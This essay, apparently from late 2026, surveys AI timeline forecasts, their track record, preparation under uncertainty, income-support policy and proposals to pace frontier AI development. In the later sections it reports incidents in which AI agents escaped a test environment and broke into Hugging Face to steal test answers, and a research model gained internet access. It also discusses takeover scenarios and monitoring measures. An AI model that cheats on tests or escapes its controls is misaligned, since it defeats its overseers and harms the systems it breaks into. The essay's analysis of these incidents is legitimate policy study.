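The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that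 such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The word "every" makes this a strict test: AI could transform most offices and still fail it in one occupation. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what AI will be able to do. Readers complained that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an early summary of the panel's answers, had blurred that difference, and the institute corrected it.

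The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance moves the date by which AGI has even odds of arriving to the late 2050s. The early end of the range matters more for planning. The median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2039, assuming it comes this century, or about 20% without that assumption.

The panel also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10. Many of them must therefore think AI could matter as much as agriculture before it meets the strict definition of AGI.

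Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and American adults whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of those who responded, 91% of staff and 39% of the adults said yes. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the August surveys covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and 44% of the public said yes in a September survey. The question is about ability in one kind of work, so a person could say yes and, without contradiction, not expect AGI until 2050.

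TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of Anthropic staff, and about the same share of the public, think AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expect it to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Staff see new models early, so they may have a better idea of how fast AI is improving, but they also share the company's commercial interest in high expectations.

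Even the public expects economic growth to speed up. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the median American's answers imply growth of 5.4% in 2030, compared with 2.2% last year. The median for Anthropic's staff is 17.1%, and most of them also expect unemployment above 12%.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI did much better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than forecasters in a 2022 tournament had expected, and that superforecasters were further off than AI experts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same pattern over the past 18 months. The table combines some of Todd's examples with others from the panel and *AI 2027*.

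| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | AI produced a proof in September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
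| Best score on a standard coding test, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Large effects on employment or economic growth by now (most forecasters) | None | None |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Estimates ranged from 30% at the panel's bottom quartile to 81% at the top (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In 2026, AI produced a proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

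People who expected fast AI progress have generally made better forecasts. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

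Predictions about AI at work have tended to be too early. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September and counted four as wrong. Three of the wrong predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, and that it would join the workforce as agents, all by dates that have passed. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal in a mathematics competition. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but Naam finds that *AI 2027* also overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can do, by more than a factor of 100.

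A government that trusted the typical forecast of AI's abilities would have been unprepared, but acting on the boldest predictions about jobs would have been years too early.

### Why some problems can't wait

Someone who expects superintelligence could still argue for waiting. If it turns out to be hostile, no other preparation will matter, and if it does what people want, people can ask it to solve everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later. But they think the argument fails in several other cases.

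Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country. Better AI would then come too late to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power by itself, since it would be easier for AI to take over with help from people who already had some power.

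Early decisions can also be hard to undo. The rules and customs that countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. The last major space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new space agreements by around 2027, and those could still be in force when AI makes it profitable to mine asteroids.

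Institutions also take years to build. If a treaty takes eight years to negotiate and bring into force, countries that want it by 2039 must begin by 2031. A planner who accepts the panel's one-in-five chance of superintelligence for 2039 can therefore think the work urgent without expecting superintelligence by 2030. Leaders also need time to learn about AI, because they will have to rely on what they already know when they make decisions about it.

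Finally, people can agree to share power more easily before they know who will have it. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning a race to superintelligence and its rival has 20%. They could agree to divide the benefits 80:20 whoever wins. If each country values a share by its square root, so that the first portion matters most, then:

- The leader values a certain 80% at 0.89, and an 80% chance of everything at 0.80.
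- The rival values a certain 20% at 0.45, and a 20% chance of everything at 0.20.

Both countries gain by signing the agreement. But once the leader has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth only 0.89. That is why the countries should agree early, but it is also the plan's main weakness, because the winner would have good reason to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging, and hope AI could help.

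### Why early plans can do harm

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give one of the better reasons to distrust detailed plans. They concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. People writing rules for superintelligence today will presumably miss many too. Rules based on a wrong guess can be worse than none, because companies spend money obeying them and officials may believe they have dealt with the problem.

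Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists shows how acting on a confident prediction can do harm. He said hospitals should stop training them, and training one in the United States takes about nine years after a first degree. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would now face a shortage that nobody could fix before the mid-2030s.

Drastic measures can do damage on a larger scale. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few approved companies. They argue that if AI is an ordinary technology, this would reduce competition and concentrate power, which are among the dangers they worry about most. It would also leave society dependent on those companies' security. Because a measure that reduces one danger may increase another, they don't think governments can simply compromise between the two views of AI.

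Talk of urgency may also speed up the race that people want to prepare for. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that anyone who believes AGI is certain has a strong reason to build it first. If AGI does prove inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much belief adds to the race. Companies already earning $100 billion a year from AI would compete hard whatever anyone believed about superintelligence. The same belief can also lead countries to negotiate, since they would have little reason to sign a treaty about something they thought would never happen.

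### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think the people who predict a transformation carry most of the burden of proof. They argue that anyone who says AGI is on the horizon must defend three claims:

1. Non-biological intelligence is possible, and people could recognise it.
2. Long-run history is a reliable guide to future technology.
3. Technology will keep growing exponentially.

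They don't think science can settle any of these, so knowing how AI works doesn't make someone an authority on them. They want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate too.

The argument works well against certainty about the conclusion. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Someone who wants to be 95% sure of the conclusion has to be more than 98% sure of each claim. Fisher and Severini accept that calling AGI likely is easier to defend than calling it certain.

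This argument works less well against planning. A 51% chance, or even a 10% chance, of enormous change would be a good reason to prepare if preparation were cheap, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The list also includes claims that need not be true for AI to change work. AI could replace an accountant even if philosophers didn't consider it intelligent and technology as a whole wasn't growing exponentially.

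Predictions of slow change also depend on guesses. Theodore Modis, a forecaster and leading critic of Kurzweil's exponential curves, fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at about 72% of the population, according to Fisher and Severini. In the United States it is now around 92%. So neither those who expect fast change nor those who expect slow change can claim that their view is the default.

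### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means acting now to help a society cope with developments it can't predict. They would protect institutions such as a free press, bring more technical experts into government, strengthen defences against known dangers, and help defenders use AI as well as attackers do. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Governments would fund research on risks, track how people use AI, protect employees who reveal problems, and require companies to report accidents.

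This is also a kind of planning now, and much of it matches what MacAskill and Moorhouse want. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can estimate the chance of superintelligence well enough to base policy on it. They prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own view turned out to be wrong.

Resilience depends on having time to learn from mistakes. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault in its software can fix it, and other hospitals can learn from it, but if a country's army helps someone seize permanent power, the country has no chance to correct the mistake. Resilience is a strong answer to the dangers of ordinary technology and to many of those of fast change, but societies also need stricter precautions wherever one failure could be final.

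### A decision table

Numbers, even invented ones, make the disagreement easier to locate. Suppose fast change would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared society, and preparation would prevent 30 of them. Preparation takes resources worth 5 units, whether or not fast change comes. The chance of fast change is 20%, roughly the panel's figure for AGI by 2039.

| | Fast change (20%) | Slow change (80%) | Average cost |
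|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 70 + 5 = 75 | 5 | 19 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 20 |

Preparing is slightly better. It is worthwhile when the chance of fast change, multiplied by the harm prevented, is greater than the cost. Here the break-even chance is 5 ÷ 30, or about 17%. The next table uses different assumptions.

| What changes | Average cost of preparing | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
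|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of fast change is 10% | 12 | 10 | Wait |
| Preparation prevents 20 units of harm instead of 30 | 21 | 20 | Wait |
| Preparation also does 10 units of harm if change is slow | 27 | 20 | Wait |
| Preparing feeds a race and raises the chance of fast change to 25% | 22.5 | 20 | Wait |
| Preparation also brings 3 units of benefit if change is slow | 16.6 | 20 | Prepare |
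| Fast change costs 500 units and preparation prevents 150, but the chance is only 5% | 22.5 | 25 | Prepare |

Fisher and Severini worry about races. If races raised the chance of fast change from 20% to just 21.5%, waiting would be better than planning now. But if the harm from fast change is very large, even people who think it unlikely should prepare.

A society can also wait for better evidence and prepare only if change turns out to be fast. It then loses nothing if change is slow, but starts late if change is fast. If late preparation prevents only 10 units of harm, the loss under fast change is 90 units of remaining harm plus 5 for preparation, or 95. The average loss is 20% of that, or 19, the same as for preparing now. Waiting would be better if a late start could prevent 15 units, and preparing now would be better if it could prevent only 5.

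MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about slow institutions therefore matters more than the exact date of superintelligence. A government can wait for evidence before writing a tax rule that takes a year, but it can't safely wait to start on a treaty that takes a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any probability in the table, and they are right that these numbers aren't enough to decide the question. But a government that waits is also assuming that fast change is unlikely, that preparation wouldn't help much, or that it could catch up later.

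### What helps in both cases

Measures that are useful even if change is slow are the easiest to justify, since people can support them without agreeing about superintelligence.

| Measure | If change is slow | If change is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Track what AI can do and how it affects jobs | Improves ordinary education and employment policy | Gives earlier warning |
| Train officials to use and judge AI | Improves public services | Lets governments keep up and use AI's advice |
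| Fix software flaws and strengthen other defences | Prevents ordinary attacks | Prevents much more dangerous ones |
| Make income support rise automatically with unemployment | Helps in any recession | Reaches people without waiting for a new law |
| Agree how to share power and wealth after superintelligence | Has little use | May be impossible to arrange later |
| Limit the best AI to a few companies | Reduces competition and delays benefits | May keep it from some attackers, but concentrates power |

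The income support listed in the table suits a wide range of outcomes. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* describes an economic model in which unemployment stays within its historical range as long as AI no more than roughly doubles normal growth. If growth in the model is faster than any in economic history, office workers' wages and job prospects suffer, even though society as a whole is much richer. Support tied to unemployment would cost little extra in the milder scenarios.

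Plans that help only if change is fast can still be worth making when they take little effort. A government can write an emergency plan now and use it only after an agreed warning sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the sign could be the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. This would need an exact definition, because officials could disagree about whether the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents is close to half the work.

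Expensive measures that would do harm if AI advances slowly need much stronger evidence. The forecasts don't provide it, because even those by experts who study AI full time differ by decades.

### Building wealth or building skills

Individuals face a similar choice. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that if AI will replace everything people do within a few years, it may make sense to get rich as fast as possible before skills lose their value. Many people in Silicon Valley are trying to do this, and some joke that those who don't will become a "permanent underclass". If AI will mostly make people more capable, as Narayanan expects, now is the best time to build skills that work well with it, including judgement and taste. Those who choose money and turn out to be wrong about AI may have missed the best years in history for learning.

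The opposite mistake is to spend five years training for a job and then find that AI does all of it. Someone who does this loses both the time and the savings spent on training. Suppose one job pays $20,000 a year more than another for the next five years, or $100,000 in total, but the lower-paid job teaches skills that will add $10,000 a year to the person's pay after that. Ignoring interest, the skills have to stay valuable for ten years, until about 2041, to make up the difference.

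The panel estimates about a one-in-four chance of AGI by then, so the skills would probably be worth having. An Anthropic employee who expects AI to do most of their work by 2030 might reasonably take the money. But even they shouldn't assume the skills would be worthless, because AI that does most of a job can make the remaining tasks more valuable, as with the home inspector.

Most people don't have to choose between preparing for fast change and preparing for slow change. Saving part of each pay cheque, learning to use AI well and keeping up friendships are useful at either speed. Giving up a degree or borrowing heavily to invest makes sense only if change is fast, and can ruin someone if it isn't. People who support a family on one income have good reason to save more than the odds of fast change alone would justify, because most households, unlike governments, can't borrow enough to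 get through a bad decade.

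## What has been proposed and tried

Households can save money and learn new skills, but changing tax law, testing AI models and deciding how fast to build the next ones are up to governments and AI companies. Both have produced many plans since June 2026. Plans to protect incomes can draw on decades of trials, whereas attempts to slow AI have so far lasted only days or weeks.

### Incomes and jobs

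Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues that economic policy can't give people a purpose, but it can buy time by slowing job losses and supporting those who lose their income. He would accept some inefficiency, because he expects productivity gains from AI to pay for it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework Anthropic released with the essay, which ties each measure to the unemployment rate:

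| Unemployment | Measures |
|---|---|
| Around 5% | Investment accounts for every child at birth, wage insurance, training subsidies, reform of occupational licences |
| Around 10% | More generous unemployment insurance and help with basic needs |
| Above historic highs | Basic income, a national AI investment fund, higher taxes on capital gains |

The unemployment rate is a poor warning sign of the harm seen so far, because it has stayed low while young people struggle to get first jobs. A trigger based on the share of people in their twenties who have jobs would probably go off sooner.

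Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. In Amodei's version, someone who goes from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive the missing $15,000, which makes it easier to start again in a new field. An American programme for workers aged 50 and over whose jobs went abroad paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme paid for itself.

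A Canadian trial in the 1990s was less encouraging. In *Testing a Re-employment Incentive for Displaced Workers*, Bloom and colleagues (1999) randomly offered some people who had lost their jobs 75% of any drop in pay if they took a new job, for up to two years. The offer had little effect on how quickly they found work. Wage insurance also depends on there being other jobs to move into, and it does nothing for graduates who have never had a job.

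The results of retraining depend on the kind of training. Fortson and colleagues (2017) ran a large randomised trial of the main American job programmes and found that access to training money did not noticeably raise earnings within 30 months, although one-to-one help from staff did. Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed trials of programmes that trained low-paid workers for particular industries with good jobs, and found earnings gains of about 12% to 34%. Those programmes screened their applicants, so they may not work as well for everyone. They also depend on predicting which industries will still be hiring, which is harder if AI improves quickly.

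The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in September 2026 that, of the American workers who must change occupation, about one in seven could do so with little retraining. The rest would need much more retraining or a different kind of help.

Amodei also suggests tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. Italy has long paid firms to cut hours instead of staff. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) found that this saved jobs while the payments lasted but brought workers no lasting benefit. Temporary help is reasonable in a recession, but if AI has permanently taken over the work, the payments only delay the job losses, which Amodei would say is their purpose.

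#### Basic income and capital accounts

If the demand for human work falls permanently, Amodei thinks governments will probably have to support a large part of the workforce indefinitely. The largest recent American trial of basic income gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with some of the money coming from Sam Altman. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a control group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. This is some evidence against the fear that basic income makes everyone stop working. But the recipients lived among people who earned wages and knew the money would end, so the trial provides little evidence about a country where most people have no job to go back to.

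The cost is a bigger obstacle. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the economy. Amodei expects rapid growth to supply the tax base, and if the economy doubled, the same payment would cost a twentieth of it. A government that promised the payment before that growth arrived would need another source of money.

Capital accounts give people a share of companies' profits instead of a monthly payment. The United States has a small version. Under a July 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the deposit grew 7% a year, it would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18. That would replace less than two months' wages, although a later government could pay much more into the same accounts.

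#### What governments have enacted

Apart from those accounts, the United States has done little that would help people who lose their jobs to AI. Its programme for workers displaced by trade, which included the wage insurance, stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress didn't renew it. Since July 2026, low-income students have been able to use federal grants for job-training courses as short as eight weeks.

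Singapore gives citizens aged 40 and over a S$4,000 training credit, and those who take an approved full-time course can get up to S$3,000 a month for up to two years. Since April 2025, people who lose a job through no fault of their own can receive up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for another. The monthly training allowance matters because a 45-year-old with children often can't afford to stop earning, even when the course is free. But Singapore is a small, rich city-state that can consult its main employers directly, and its scheme hasn't been tested during mass job losses.

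### Faster institutions

Amodei supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI companies disclose their safety procedures. By June he wanted regulation closer to that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release only because of those dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism.

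The American government has already blocked releases of AI models without having clear standards for them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and that officials made OpenAI delay another. With clear standards, companies would know in advance what requirements they have to meet.

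*Alex Amadori's Shortform* objects that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI, not only its release. Amadori works at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Events that summer gave this objection a good deal of support. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. One of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check before release would not have covered that model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei's later proposals also cover training and internal use.

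Tests also need consequences, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a rule on risk reports that a reluctant company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it actually uses. In late September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's own plan for regulation because it lists duties that must be carried out in sequence without stating their prerequisites. For example, a regulator can't enforce a test for self-improvement until somebody has built a good one.

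For technologies that AI helps to invent, Amodei worries more about rules being too slow. New drugs typically spend seven to eight years with American or European regulators. He wants those agencies to decide now what proof they would need to accept a computer simulation in place of an animal test, or past patients' data in place of a control group. They could then use these methods as soon as they worked. He also wants the agencies to accept more "surrogate endpoints", early signs such as a blood test result that stand in for the outcome patients care about.

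Surrogate measures can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting the patients to live longer. A randomised trial published in 1989 found that two of the drugs raised the death rate. Agencies would therefore need to keep following patients after early approval and withdraw drugs that fail.

Better measurement of AI's effect on jobs is the cheapest proposal, and almost nobody opposes it. Governments can draw on tax and payroll records that no AI company can see. Asking employers works less well. In March 2025 New York began asking companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and in the first months none said yes. Some may have had no such layoffs to report, but companies also have nothing to gain from reporting them.

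AI can also help officials make decisions. A British government tool sorts the public's replies to consultations by theme, and in an early trial on about 2,000 replies it found nearly the same themes as officials did. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), AI drafted statements for groups that disagreed about British politics, and participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Neither tool makes the decision itself, but Amodei proposes a further safeguard, that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

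### Slowing AI down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, but didn't ask any company to slow down.

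The signatories wanted the government's help because a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors, and the danger remains. If every company slowed down, each might be safer and keep its position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of this problem. Competitors that agreed among themselves to hold back their products might also break the laws against cartels.

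On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must now improve their models more slowly, though progress would still seem fast. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do enormous damage. He fears that such a group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought researchers could have done little with the pause proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to learn from, but that an extra year or two spent on making AI safer could now greatly reduce the risk.

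His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

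Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Hassabis had already proposed an industry body to test models before release.

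Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to protect American dominance and shut China out, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both governments have since shifted their positions a little. Besides the accord with the six companies, the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

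#### What companies have done

OpenAI has stopped some of its work at least three times. It paused model training after the Hugging Face incident in July. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that such training now runs without a live internet connection, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

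These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it wants to and use the time to fix a specific problem, but not that it would stop for long or when a rival was about to overtake it.

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company moved staff to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. It is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that period, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

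The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast AI is advancing. Suppose a company can't start building the next generation until the wait is over. The table shows how many generations it could build in a year, using 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
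| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

The longer wait would therefore limit a company to about five generations a year, however fast AI became at building its successor. The 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Neither wait limits how much better each generation is, and in practice staff would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so both would slow progress less than the table suggests.

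In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI needs six more generations after it starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits under Amodei's proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, about the extra year that Amodei says could make a large difference.

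#### The lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

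Given those warnings, the companies now have to explain why they sell something they describe as so dangerous. But a court would have to decide which models count as too advanced and what would allow work to resume, and judges usually have little basis for deciding either. A California court also can't bind a laboratory in China.

### What a verifiable slowdown needs

A slowdown that rivals can trust needs a trigger that starts it, a condition that ends it, somebody other than the companies to judge whether each has happened, and a way to catch cheats. The attempts and proposals so far compare as follows:

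| | Trigger | End condition | Who judges | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | A model gained internet access | OpenAI was satisfied with its new controls | OpenAI | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's training delay | A wish for better security and alignment | Anthropic is satisfied, in January at the earliest | Anthropic | Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A model advances the state of the art | 14 days pass | Anthropic | Evaluators, if they see enough |
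| Amodei's proposed law | A large gain in ability | 60 to 90 days pass, unless the regulator extends the wait | A government agency | Audits and evaluators |

What starts and ends a slowdown depends on what the slowdown limits. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht separates three methods. Governments could limit what goes into AI development, such as computing power. They could set safety standards that a company must meet before it continues development. Or they could cap how much progress a company makes in a given time. Leicht thinks a lasting scheme would need all three in sequence.

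Limits on computing power are the easiest to measure, but Leicht thinks they are also easy to game. A company could describe a training run as something else, or get more from the same chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the gains would cancel out a 50% cut in computing power in less than eight months. Safety standards avoid that problem, but they depend on tests that a model can't recognize as tests.

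Detecting cheats is the hardest part of enforcing limits on AI development. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with arms control. The test ban treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries couldn't reliably detect those. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

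Evaluators inside the companies could see the difference. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors work for the government. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that banks listen to them because they face serious penalties if they don't. Suppose a secret training run would be worth $10 billion to a company even if it got caught, and inspectors would catch it half the time. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion for cheating to lose money on average. Today's evaluators can publish criticism, but they can't fine anyone. Mowshowitz also thinks that they have had less access than the companies promised, mainly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

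### China, self-interest and speeding up while asking to slow down

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China could take the lead. Because of this risk, Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. He wants tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Mowshowitz and Leicht think the lead is already large enough to allow some caution.

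Chip controls may make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a race between two countries, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the follower sprints when the leader pauses. It stops sprinting if it becomes convinced that losing control of AI would be very damaging, but not if it simply has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents like the one at Hugging Face could achieve more than further export rules. In the model, agreement also becomes less likely the more each side believes that the winner takes everything, as Trump has said in public.

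Critics on the left and right also suspect that the companies mainly want to protect themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would keep out newcomers, and says METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but concludes that the company winning that competition shouldn't set the pace.

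Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) offers a useful way to judge this. Anthropic gives up money and secrecy by letting evaluators in, so its promise to do so is some evidence of its intentions. A company gives up much less by supporting rules that also bind its competitors, and three chief executives did so in one weekend without naming a speed. METR publicly concluded that Anthropic had understated how fast its models were improving, which is evidence against the charge that METR's ties to the company have made it uncritical. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report, which supports Karpf's point that outsiders need legal powers.

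The most damaging objection is that Anthropic kept releasing models while it was asking for a slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November, then sold shares to the public ten days later. Anthropic had told investors in its October filing about a training delay of more than a month. Nobody outside the company can confirm the delay, because nobody outside saw the original schedule, but a false statement in the filing could have brought legal trouble.

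Amodei replies that pacing never meant stopping, and that a company has more influence over the rest of the industry when it leads. His argument is consistent, but it would also justify almost any release. January will be a better test, because Anthropic has said it will postpone training again if its safety work isn't good enough by then. It would lose a lot by postponing while OpenAI and Google carried on. If training starts on time, outsiders will learn little, because Anthropic set both the date and the standard.
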